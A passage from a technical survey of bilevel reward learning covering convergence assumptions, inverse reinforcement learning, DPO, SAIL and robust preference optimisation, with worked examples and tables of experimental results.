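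Zeng and colleagues list A-PARL as a method for regularised reinforcement learning, but the published version has no regulariser in its lower level. They also give a sample complexity of ε⁻⁴ for Thoma and colleagues' method, as in the table above, whereas Saxena and colleagues list none. For Shen and colleagues' penalty method, Saxena and colleagues give 1/ε reward updates, while Yang and colleagues give λ/ε. Yang and colleagues also note that λ must grow at least as fast as 1/√ε, which makes the count at least ε⁻¹·⁵.

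Saxena and colleagues also say that they remove the assumption of a unique lower-level optimum. They define the problem in terms of one selected optimum that varies smoothly with the reward. Assuming that such an optimum exists is weaker than assuming global uniqueness, but it still rules out jumps between optima.

### Stationary points

All of these rates are for convergence to a stationary point, where the hypergradient is zero, but the reward at that point need not be good. In the two-action example at φ = 5 and τ = 0.5, the squared hypergradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which would satisfy almost any tolerance. But f is 0.125 to three decimal places, the worst value it can approach. The hypergradient is small because the policy barely changes with the reward.

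The theorems also differ in which iteration's reward they cover. Zeng and colleagues bound the smallest expected squared hypergradient over all iterations, but a designer who cannot measure hypergradients precisely does not know which iteration achieved it. Gaur and colleagues bound the expected squared hypergradient at an iteration picked at random, so a designer can obtain a reward the bound covers by picking an iteration the same way.

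Even a perfect guarantee would not correct the distorted reward in the 90:10 comparison example, because the distortion comes from f itself.

### Several optima and hardness

When the lower level has several optima, the outcome can depend on how training started. Suppose two routes to a goal earn the same reward, but the upper objective f penalises one of them because it damages the floor. Without an entropy bonus, any mixture of the routes is optimal for the lower level. Policy-gradient training converges to a mixture that depends on the initial policy, so two runs with the same reward can have very different values of f.

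Researchers deal with this by specifying which optimum to use. Gaur and colleagues survey several approaches, including methods that use the upper objective to choose among the optima of a convex lower level, and selection maps that assign a particular stationary point to each φ. In their own analysis, they select the best response inside the ball around the reference policy, which may not be the best policy overall. They prove that it is the best over a larger region only under an additional PL assumption. Zeng and colleagues select the optimal policy with the highest entropy. In the example, that policy would use both routes, which may not be what the designer wants.

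For a general non-convex lower-level problem, even evaluating one reward is hard. If f is the negative of J, computing f(φ, θ*(φ)) means finding the global maximum of J, which is NP-hard for arbitrary smooth functions. A fully general bilevel algorithm would have to solve this problem for every reward it evaluated.

Convexity alone does not remove the difficulty. Salas's follower has a linear objective, but its best response is still discontinuous. *On Finding Small Hyper-gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2024) shows that finding a stationary point can be intractable for a standard class of first-order algorithms when the lower level is convex but not strongly convex. The paper also gives positive results under the PL condition. Guarantees for reward learning therefore depend on structure beyond convexity, such as the contraction in the soft Bellman equation or the curvature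 of a KL penalty.

### The bias from regularisation

Adding an entropy bonus or KL penalty changes the problem so that it has this structure. The change biases the result only if the designer wants the result for an unregularised policy.

With |A| actions, the entropy bonus adds at most τ log|A| at each step, or τ log|A|/(1 − γ) in total, so the regularised optimum falls short of the best return by at most that total. With five actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1.6, compared with a maximum possible return of 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

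The upper objective can change much more than the return, because two policies with nearly equal returns may behave very differently. In the two-action example at τ = 0.1, a reward of φ = 0.05 gives p = 0.62 and f = 0.0075, which looks close to ideal. Without the bonus, the optimal policy for the same reward always takes A, and f rises to 0.125.

Zeng and colleagues bound the difference between the regularised and unregularised policies by a constant times τ, and prove a similar bound for the hypergradient. The constant contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴. With two actions and γ = 0.9, it is at least 95,000, so the bound is uninformative for a single state unless τ is below about 0.000015. The bound also relies on the invertible-Hessian assumption and can fail without it. In the two-action example, if φ is a tenth of τ, the regularised policy takes A with probability 0.525 however small τ is, while the unregularised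 policy always takes A, so no fixed multiple of τ can bound the difference.

The ε⁻¹⁰ rate reflects the cost of removing the bias. The squared error has one part proportional to τ² from regularisation and another proportional to 1/(λ²τ⁴) from the penalty. Lowering τ reduces the regularisation error but increases the penalty error. With Zeng and colleagues' schedule, both fall as k^(−1/10) over k iterations. (Their conclusion gives the sample complexity as ε^(−1/10), but their theorem implies ε⁻¹⁰.)

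Even this rate may be optimistic, because it relies on the PL constant shrinking only in proportion to τ. In the two-action example with φ = 1, the largest possible constant at the optimum is 0.0525 at τ = 0.5, 0.0044 at τ = 0.25 and 0.0000045 at τ = 0.1. Halving τ from 0.5 cuts the constant by a factor of 12, and it shrinks exponentially as τ is reduced further.

Zeng and colleagues say that their condition holds if every action keeps a minimum probability, but a policy cannot maintain that minimum as it approaches a deterministic optimum. With a minimum of 1%, the optimal policy in the example breaks the condition once τ falls below about 0.22. They describe their theorem as the first finite-sample guarantee for the unregularised problem, but its assumptions fail in the unregularised limit.

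### Constraints and several followers

Constraints on the policy can make the best response non-differentiable even when it is unique. Suppose a safety rule in the two-action example limits p to 0.8. At τ = 0.5, the limit starts to bind at φ = 0.69, where dp/dφ drops from 0.32 to zero. Jiang, He and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization*, study the conditions that papers use to exclude such kinks. One condition requires every constraint that the optimum touches to have a positive Lagrange multiplier, and this fails at φ = 0.69. Changing the limit to 0.81 only moves the kink. Jiang and colleagues prove that for some problems, no small change to the objective or constraints makes the conditions hold at every upper-level decision. However, an arbitrarily small random change makes them hold at almost every decision, with probability one. The exceptions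 still matter because the hypergradient formulas become ill-conditioned near them, and when the lower level is not strongly convex, a local optimum can disappear there.

With several followers, the lower level is a game, and the best response becomes an equilibrium in which each follower responds to the others. The game can have several equilibria even if each follower has a unique best response to the others' choices. For example, two drivers choosing a side of the road can both keep left or both keep right. If a designer rewards them for avoiding collisions, the hypergradient is well defined only once the designer specifies which equilibrium to use.

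## Learning rewards from demonstrations

Recorded behaviour, like comparisons, is evidence about what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the recorded behaviour of an expert, who may be a person or a program. When the upper objective is likelihood, computing the hypergradient doesn't require a Hessian, and for some reward families every stationary point is a global optimum.

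### Likelihood as the upper objective

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, pose the problem as

maximise L(φ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ log π*(a_t|s_t)] over φ,

where π* is the entropy-regularised best response to r_φ. (This is a different group from the Zeng and colleagues of the penalty method with a decaying τ.) L is high if a policy trained on the reward would often do what the expert did. In the notation used so far, f = −L. The demonstrations are a fixed dataset, but the two levels do not separate as they do for a fixed set of comparisons, because L contains the trained policy's own probabilities.

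The gradient follows in three steps:

1. The softmax form of the policy gives τ log π*(a|s) = r_φ(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s).
2. Add this up along the expert's trajectories, with weight γᵗ on step t. On average, the next-state value at each step cancels the current-state value at the following step, and only the first one survives: τL = E_expert[Σ γᵗ r_φ] − E[V*(s₀)].
3. As already derived, ∇V*(s₀) is the expected discounted sum of ∇r_φ under π*.

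Therefore

∇L = (1/τ)(E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r_φ] − E_π*[Σ γᵗ ∇r_φ]).

A trainer can estimate both averages by differentiating the reward model along trajectories. τL is the expert's reward minus the highest value any policy could reach, so the envelope theorem applies and the Hessian drops out. The true return in reward shaping does not have this form. Zeng and colleagues fix τ at 1, so their version has no 1/τ factor.

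In the two-action example, the two averages are the expert's and the policy's probabilities of picking A. If the expert picks A half the time, the gradient at φ = 1 and τ = 0.5 is (0.5 − 0.881)/0.5 = −0.76, so the designer should lower φ. The gradient is zero at φ = 0, where the policy also picks A half the time. At φ = 5, where the squared-error objective was almost flat, the gradient is −1.00.

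When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, ∇r_φ is the feature vector, and the gradient of L is zero when the policy's expected discounted features match the expert's. Zeng and colleagues prove that in this case L is concave and the problem is the dual of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for finding the most random policy whose expected features match the expert's.

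### The ML-IRL algorithm

Their algorithm, ML-IRL, uses a single loop:

1. Compute the current policy's action values under the current reward, including entropy bonuses, and take their softmax as the new policy.
2. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
3. Sum the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, and move φ a small step in the direction of the expert's sum minus the policy's.

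As in M-SoBiRL, the policy can keep up with the reward if the reward changes slowly. The average squared gradient falls as 1/√K over K iterations, even when the reward is a neural network. The theorem does not require convexity in the policy parameters, but it assumes exact action values, so K is not the number of environment samples. In the experiments, ten episodes of soft actor-critic replaced step 1.

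The main experiment used five MuJoCo robots, with one expert trajectory for each. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning, and f-IRL infers a reward by matching the states the expert visits. The scores are true returns averaged over six seeds.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only reward | ML-IRL, state–action reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
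| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better version of ML-IRL beats f-IRL in every row, but its lead clearly exceeds the variation between seeds only in Ant. With ten expert trajectories, f-IRL scored highest in Hopper and Humanoid.

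The method outperforms behaviour cloning by a large margin, even though both maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions. If the reward could be set freely for each state and action, r = τ log π̂ would make any cloned policy π̂ the best response, and the two methods would share an optimum. The advantage must therefore come from restrictions on the reward (here a network with two hidden layers of 64 units) and from training in the environment, which teaches the policy what to do in states missing from the demonstrations.

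### Adding preferences

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both kinds of data. Their formulation, AIHF (Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback), is

maximise w·L(φ) + E[log σ(R_φ(d₁) − R_φ(d₂))] over φ,

where people preferred d₁ to d₂, w sets the weight of the demonstrations, and the lower level trains the policy on r_φ with a KL penalty. The comparisons are a fixed dataset, so they contribute only a fit term, and with w = 0 the problem becomes standard RLHF.

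The algorithm alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy on the current reward. It then samples a demonstration, an answer from the policy and a labelled pair, and moves φ along

w(∇R_φ(demonstration) − ∇R_φ(policy's answer)) + (1 − P_φ)(∇R_φ(d₁) − ∇R_φ(d₂)),

where P_φ is the predicted probability of the label. The exact demonstration gradient has a factor 1/β, which the paper omits. Omitting it has the same effect as multiplying w by β. The convergence rate is again 1/√K.

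Standard RLHF for language models also uses demonstrations, but only to train the starting policy. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem that has two answers and β = 1. If 100 demonstrations split evenly between the answers and ten comparisons favour the first by 6 to 4, RLHF chooses the first answer 60% of the time, because the final policy adds the noisy reward learned from the comparisons to the reward implicit in the demonstrations. AIHF pools the data and chooses the first answer with probability 56/110, or about 51%.

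The same addition can cause an error that more data would not fix. If both datasets favour the first answer 60:40, RLHF chooses it 69% of the time and AIHF 60%, however large the datasets are. This is an error only if the demonstrators and the raters follow the same reward with the same amount of randomness. If the demonstrations come from average writers and the raters can recognise better writing, a designer may want the policy to choose the first answer more than 60% of the time.

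The control experiments used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with 10,000 demonstration samples and 20,000 preference samples. The preference data compared only low- and medium-quality behaviour. In Hopper, for instance, the rejected data had an average return of 2,345, the preferred data 3,025 and the demonstrations 3,560. AIHF started from a random policy, while RLHF and a method without a reward model started from one trained by behaviour cloning. AIHF still finished above both in all three tasks, in learning curves averaged over three runs. The comparison has no ML-IRL baseline trained on the demonstrations alone, so it does not establish that the preferences helped.

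Li and colleagues first trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. The table gives scores for a 1-billion-parameter policy with 10,000 demonstrations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
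|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the comparisons helped RLHF much more than AIHF, which suggests that most of AIHF's lead came from using the demonstrations in the reward.

The 7-billion-parameter experiment used 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. The average over six standard benchmarks was 59.5% for the starting model, 63.2% for DPO and 64.8% for AIHF. Two simplified versions of AIHF without a separate reward model reached 64.3% and 64.5%, so the explicit two-level structure added at most half a point. PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for training the policy, did not fit on the available hardware, so the policy instead learned from pairs of its own highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The "RLHF" baseline was Zephyr-7B-beta, which its developers had trained with DPO, so the comparison includes no conventional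 RLHF.

The reward model scored 72.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the better answer higher, compared with 71.2% for one trained on comparisons alone. The whole gain came from reasoning questions (76.8% compared with 69.2%), and the scores for ordinary and difficult chat fell slightly.

### Rewards from fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of human-written answers, which makes it behaviour cloning for language models. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces this objective with the likelihood problem above, using a KL penalty in the lower level. Each reward update, scaled by 1/β, raises the reward of the human answer and lowers that of an answer the model wrote.

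Their first algorithm, RFT, trains a separate reward model. In the experiments it ran for only one round, with all the model's answers sampled before reward training began. The answers therefore don't change as the reward is trained, which removes the feedback that would stop the reward from growing too large. Suppose the expert in the two-action example takes A with probability 0.881, so that the correct reward is φ = 1. If the model's answers always come from a policy that takes A with probability 0.5, the gradient stays at 0.76 for every φ, and the reward keeps growing for as long as training continues.

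RFT nevertheless improved on SFT with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on 10,000 preferred answers. The same reward model selected those answers for their high scores and evaluated the results, so the test measures how well each method learned to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. In a related test, the SFT model gave rejected answers a higher probability than preferred ones, while RFT ranked them correctly even though its training data included no rejected answers.

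The second algorithm, IRFT, expresses the reward through the policy, so it trains only one model. It raised the benchmark average of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model from 59.48% to 61.03%, but two rounds of SPIN, an existing method that contrasts human answers with the model's own, reached 61.02%. On the small Pythia model, the average rose from 37.27% to 37.69%. Li and colleagues recommend generating new answers more often than SPIN does, but the Zephyr runs that did so most often scored only 59.85% and 60.25%.

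### *From Data to Rewards*

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that compares a model's output ŷ with the recorded output y. The upper-level objective is the likelihood of the data, and the lower level trains the model by policy gradient on the reward plus an entropy bonus. The aim is to use reinforcement learning where only high-quality data are available, partly because recent studies found that it makes language models forget less than supervised training does.

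One case can be solved exactly. If the data scatter around a linear prediction with Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the reward is −u(ŷ − y)², then the lower level produces a model with variance τ/(2u). This equals σ² when u = τ/(2σ²), so the penalty should be smaller when the data are noisier. With τ = 1 and σ² = 4, the right value is u = 0.125, while u = 1 would give a model with a variance of only 0.5. But a trainer who knows σ² well enough to set u has little need for the reward, since ordinary maximum likelihood has the same optimum.

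For other cases, Benechehab and colleagues either plug in the overall covariance of the outputs or learn the penalty by implicit differentiation with conjugate gradients. On synthetic data, learning the penalty brought a single reward parameter close to the theoretical optimum. On two tabular classification tasks, the plug-in rule raised accuracy from 79.8% with maximum likelihood to 82.0% for credit defaults, and from 48.6% to 52.4% for poker hands.

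They also trained models to predict the next state of HalfCheetah from three sets of recorded data. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training method | Negative log-likelihood | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.47–0.73 | 4.25–5.39 |
| Policy gradient, u = 1 | 4.20–7.96 | 1.74–2.41 |
| Policy gradient, plug-in rule | 2.67–2.90 | 1.98–2.74 |
| Policy gradient, learned penalty | 2.08–2.32 | 1.76–2.31 |

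Learning the penalty greatly improved the likelihood over u = 1, but it still fell well short of maximum likelihood on the upper level's objective. Setting u = 1 already gave most of the advantage in squared error. The plug-in rule probably suffers because the overall covariance includes variation that the inputs explain, which makes the penalty too mild. Benechehab and colleagues did not test whether the models improved control, and they left language models to future work.

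### Many rewards for one behaviour

Demonstrations cannot determine a reward completely. In the two-action example, they determine only the difference between the two rewards, divided by τ. Longer problems leave more of the reward undetermined, because potential-based shaping with any function of the state leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

This ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose action A leads to state X and B leads to state Y, and the expert receives a reward of 1 in X, one step later. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, the expert takes A with probability 0.858. A reward of 0.9 for action A itself predicts the same behaviour, so no number of demonstrations can rule it out. If the destinations are then swapped, the best policy under the true reward takes A with probability 0.142, but a policy that learned the reward for action A still takes it with probability 0.858.

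*BiCQL-ML* (2025) alternates reward updates with conservative Q-learning and states that this procedure converges to a unique reward and value function. It assumes, among other things, that the reward is bounded and varies smoothly with its parameters. These two conditions alone do not guarantee a unique reward, because if the reward network can add a small constant to every reward, other solutions have the same likelihood.

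One remedy is to make the reward depend only on the state, which rules out the false explanation in the example. However, such a reward cannot penalise particular actions, such as using too much force. Zeng and colleagues tested this remedy in simulation by learning a reward from demonstrations by a normal four-legged ant and using it to train an ant with two disabled legs. ML-IRL's state-only reward gave a return of 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL and 320 for training on the true reward. Learning a new reward in the disabled ant's environment, from the same demonstrations, gave 222. The derivation of the gradient does not cover this last case, because the values in step 2 cancel only if the expert and the learner face the same transition probabilities.

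## Reducing two levels to one in language-model alignment

A designer can substitute the policy for the reward, as IRFT does, whenever the lower level has a KL penalty and treats a whole answer as a single action. Each reward then has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. An upper objective built from comparisons does not depend on this constant, so the designer can optimise over policies directly. This removes the lower level and the Hessian or second policy it would require.

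### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Let π_ref be the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x, the lower level chooses the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

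Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only at π = π*. If the reference policy is uniform, π* is the softmax from the two-action example, with β in place of τ.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. For answers of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms, so nobody can compute it exactly. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels, which leaves

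P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(βh), with h = log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced π* in this formula with a trainable policy π_θ and fitted it to a fixed set of comparisons. If people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is −log σ(βh_θ), where h_θ is the same difference of log-ratios for π_θ. Its gradient is

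−β σ(−βh_θ) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

A descent step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. As in the fit term, pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little effect, here because the factor σ(−βh_θ) is small for them. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the language model to degenerate.

How often a DPO policy chooses an answer depends on the reference policy and β as well as on how often people prefer that answer. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. The DPO policy then chooses A 90% of the time with β = 1 and 98.8% of the time with β = 0.5. If the reference policy instead chooses A 20% of the time, the DPO policy with β = 1 chooses it 69% of the time.

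The comparisons are fixed, so the gradient has no shift term. The two levels separate, as in standard RLHF on fixed data, and DPO also removes the step of training a policy on the learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and under mild assumptions every class of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written this way.

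DPO trains one policy against a frozen reference and needs no samples from the model during training. With Adam and a reference stored at two bytes per parameter, the policy and reference together take 58% of the memory of a penalty method's two policies. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than RLHF with PPO and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

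### SAIL

Ding and colleagues make the same substitution when the answers come from the current policy. Their objective is

minimise f(θ) = E[ℓ_θ] over θ, with ℓ_θ = −log σ(βh_θ),

where π_θ writes both answers and people label them. θ now affects the loss and also the choice of pairs, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇f = E[∇ℓ_θ] + E[ℓ_θ (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) + ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

The first is the DPO gradient on fresh answers, and the second is a score-function term. (Ding and colleagues print the score function of y_w twice, but the second should be that of y_l.)

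These are the fit term and the shift term, expressed in θ. Each would have an extra factor dθ*/dφ if it were expressed in φ, and computing that factor requires a Hessian or one of its substitutes. SAIL avoids this by updating θ instead of φ. Both terms then need only first derivatives of log-probabilities, which any DPO program already computes.

The upper objective does not change. In the earlier example where people preferred A 90% of the time, θ equals φ with a uniform reference and β = 1. DPO therefore stops at the stable point, θ = 2.2, and SAIL stops at the lower optimum, about 1.1. SAIL keeps the objective's disputed bias towards pairs that are easy to predict.

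### Labels from the model itself

Labelling fresh answers requires people or a reward model. Ding and colleagues also consider letting the language model label its own answers, using its predicted preference probability σ(βh_θ). The labels then also depend on θ, which adds a third term to the gradient.

This term contains no information about what people want. When the labels follow the model's own predictions, the average loss is the entropy of those predictions, and the model can lower it only by becoming more confident. Raising one answer's predicted chance of winning from 80% to 90% lowers the average loss from 0.500 to 0.325 nats, whether or not people would agree. The DPO term averages to zero on such labels because the predictions already match them. Any information about human preferences must therefore come from the labelled dataset that SAIL mixes in.

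Ding and colleagues tested three variants. The letters in each variant's name show the sources of the prompts, answers and labels, in that order: D for the dataset, P for the policy and R for a separate reward model. Each variant mixes new pairs into ordinary DPO training and adds the extra gradient, scaled by an adjustable coefficient.

### The SAIL experiments

The first experiment, in 2024, used the half-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5-0.5B and 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each generated answer with the one people had preferred in the dataset. The table compares each variant, at its best setting, with DPO.

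| Variant | Extra gradient | Share of new pairs | Win-rate gain | Reward-model gain | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | self-labelling | 0.4 | 3.9% | 0.5 | 12% |
| DPP | score-function and self-labelling | 0.3 | 11.6% | 3.6 | 86% |
| DPR | score-function | 0.3 | 11.4% | 6.3 | 189% |

DDP increased the gap in implied reward between preferred and rejected answers by 0.45, compared with 0.03 for the other two. Ding and colleagues suspect overfitting to the kind of answers in the dataset. Self-labelling also directly encourages a wider gap, so the increase is poor evidence of better behaviour.

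They then trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback, a dataset with 64,000 prompts. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 Turbo scores the answers out of 10.

| Training | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
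| SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

Both variants that generate fresh answers beat DPO on win rate by 8 to 13 points, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score-function term, because DPO was trained without fresh answers. Ding and colleagues left iterative DPO and PPO out of their main baselines because of the compute they require. In their sweep on the small model, a coefficient of 0.2 or 0.3 on the score-function term worked best, which is weak evidence that the term helps. The exact gradient of the objective would have a coefficient of 1, well above the 0.4 at which DPP became unstable.

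### Convergence when the data shift

Most theory for these methods covers log-linear policies, in which π_θ(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for fixed features ψ. This resembles training only the last layer of a network. For such a policy, h_θ is linear in θ, so the DPO loss is convex and has no suboptimal local minima.

SAIL loses convexity because its data shift with the policy. In the 90:10 example, f rises once θ passes 1.1 and then levels off near 0.693, because the policy ends up generating pairs in which both responses are A. A convex function cannot level off after rising, so f is not convex.

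In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that SAIL's objective has the right curvature as long as β times the distance from the starting parameters stays below about 0.174. With features of length at most 1, the implied rewards of two answers then differ by less than 0.35, so the model never predicts a preference split more uneven than 59:41. This is only a sufficient condition, but most useful preferences are stronger than 59:41.

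Wu and colleagues' remedy, SAIL-RevKL, adds a second penalty, γ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), whose curvature for a log-linear policy is the Fisher information matrix. If that matrix is bounded away from zero and γ is large enough, the objective is strongly concave throughout a chosen ball around the starting parameters. Projected gradient ascent then comes within ε of the best value in the ball after roughly ε⁻¹ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is for the penalised objective, whose solution stays closer to the reference policy when γ is larger. Wu and colleagues report that SAIL-RevKL outperformed plain SAIL on MuJoCo tasks and in language-model alignment. In some of the language-model runs, they trained only the last layer to stay close to the theory.

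### Flawed preference labels

Fresh labels may also be systematically wrong, for example because raters favour long answers. A policy that trains on its own labelled answers can then learn to exploit this bias. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) allows the label probability for each pair to be wrong by up to ρ and minimises the worst-case loss.

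The worst case has a simple form. On a given pair, the losses for the two possible labels are −log σ(βh_θ) and −log σ(−βh_θ), which differ by exactly β|h_θ|. An adversary does the most damage by moving ρ of the probability to the costlier label, so

worst-case loss = SAIL loss + ρβ E|h_θ|.

The penalty is ρ times the average gap in implied reward. If people split 90:10 on a fixed pair, the best prediction with ρ = 0.05 is 85:15. If they split 54:46, which is less than 5 percentage points from even, the best prediction is 50:50.

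This formula holds for any policy with well-defined likelihood ratios. The convergence proof covers only log-linear policies with finitely many answers and assumes that the SAIL loss is smooth. The robust objective is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. About ε⁻² samples are enough to bring the squared gradient norm of its Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the objective, below ε. The returned parameters are then near an almost stationary point, but may not be almost stationary themselves.

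The experiment used a log-linear policy with seven parameters and 12 candidate answers per prompt. Qwen2.5-0.5B supplied the candidates and reference probabilities, but Li and colleagues did not fine-tune it. They biased the labels towards a style attribute whenever it conflicted with the true reward. The table gives losses averaged over ten seeds for a maximum bias of 0.075.

| Method | Loss with ideal labels | Worst-case loss | Average of \|h_θ\| |
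|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| SAIL with a tuned KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

The robust policy has a flat profile because it learns almost nothing. A policy identical to the reference has h_θ = 0 everywhere and a loss of log 2, or 0.6931, for any labels, so an untrained policy would have done as well. Li and colleagues also describe a penalty one-fortieth the size that preserves nearly all of the true reward. The experiment confirms the formula but does not show that a useful policy can also be robust.

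### Rankings of several answers

Raters often rank several answers instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer with softmax probabilities, then the best of the rest, and so on. All the answers share a prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels at every stage, and the substitution works as before. With two answers, the result is the DPO loss.

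Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, make this version robust to wrong rankings. Their loss gives weight 1 − ρ to the observed ranking and ρ to the ranking with the highest loss. They prove that the worst of the K! rankings always lists the answers from lowest to highest implied reward, so sorting is enough to find it. For log-linear policies and fixed lists of answers, the loss is convex, and order ε⁻² samples suffice to get within ε of the global optimum. When the current policy generates the lists, the objective is only weakly convex, and the guarantee is again near-stationarity after about ε⁻² samples.

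In the fixed-list experiments, Wu and colleagues corrupted the training rankings of UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt. They scored models by rank correlation with clean rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen3-8B trained on clean data scored 0.362 with the ordinary listwise loss, 0.347 with the robust loss at ρ = 0.05 and 0.316 with DPO. When the corruption moved a lower-ranked answer to first place in every training ranking, the scores were 0.103, 0.146 and 0.039 respectively. With the robust loss at ρ = 0.1, the score on corrupted data was only 0.076, so the benefit depends on tuning ρ.

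In the online experiments, the policy generated two or four answers per prompt and a frozen reward model ranked them. The second row below shows ordinary SAIL.

| Qwen3-8B training | ρ | Reward model prefers it to the starting model | GPT-4 prefers it to the dataset's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| Two answers | 0 | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| Two answers | 0.05 | 69.5% | 27.7% |
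| Four answers | 0 | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| Four answers | 0.05 | 71.9% | 28.9% |
| Four answers | 0.10 | 68.4% | 25.8% |

Longer lists of answers did not help on their own, and most of the improvement over SAIL was already present with two answers and ρ = 0.05. Ordinary SAIL did well when judged by the reward model used to train it, but gained only 0.4 points when judged by GPT-4, the outside judge. This suggests that much of what the policy learned was specific to the reward model, which a better gradient would not fix.

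### When the substitution is exact

The reduction assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward under consideration. If the class lacks some of these policies, restricting the policy also restricts the reward. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the policy must give answer A with the same probability p on both. People prefer A 90% of the time on the first prompt and 50% of the time on the second. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1.

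RLHF with a separate reward model learns reward gaps of 2.2 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. The policy trains on their average, 1.1, and chooses A 75% of the time. DPO must predict the same split for both prompts, so it fits the average label and chooses A 70% of the time. If nine in ten comparisons come from the first prompt, DPO chooses A 86% of the time, while RLHF stays at 75% as long as policy training uses both prompts equally. A large language model can represent far more policies than this example allows, but its training data and training time are finite.

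The upper objective must also depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so that β log Z(x) cancels. The term remains if the objective uses the absolute reward, as it does for a rating from 1 to 5 or a rule that accepts answers above a threshold. In reward shaping, the upper objective is the true return and does not contain the learned reward. If every policy is optimal for some reward, the substitution removes the reward from the problem and leaves ordinary training on the true return.

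Conversations with a user or a software tool cause a different difficulty because the replies are random. The optimal policy is still a softmax at each turn, but its log-ratios add up to the total reward minus both a constant and the effect of replies being better or worse than expected. Comparing two conversations from the same prompt cancels the constant but not this effect, which can differ between them.

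### Implicit and explicit reward models

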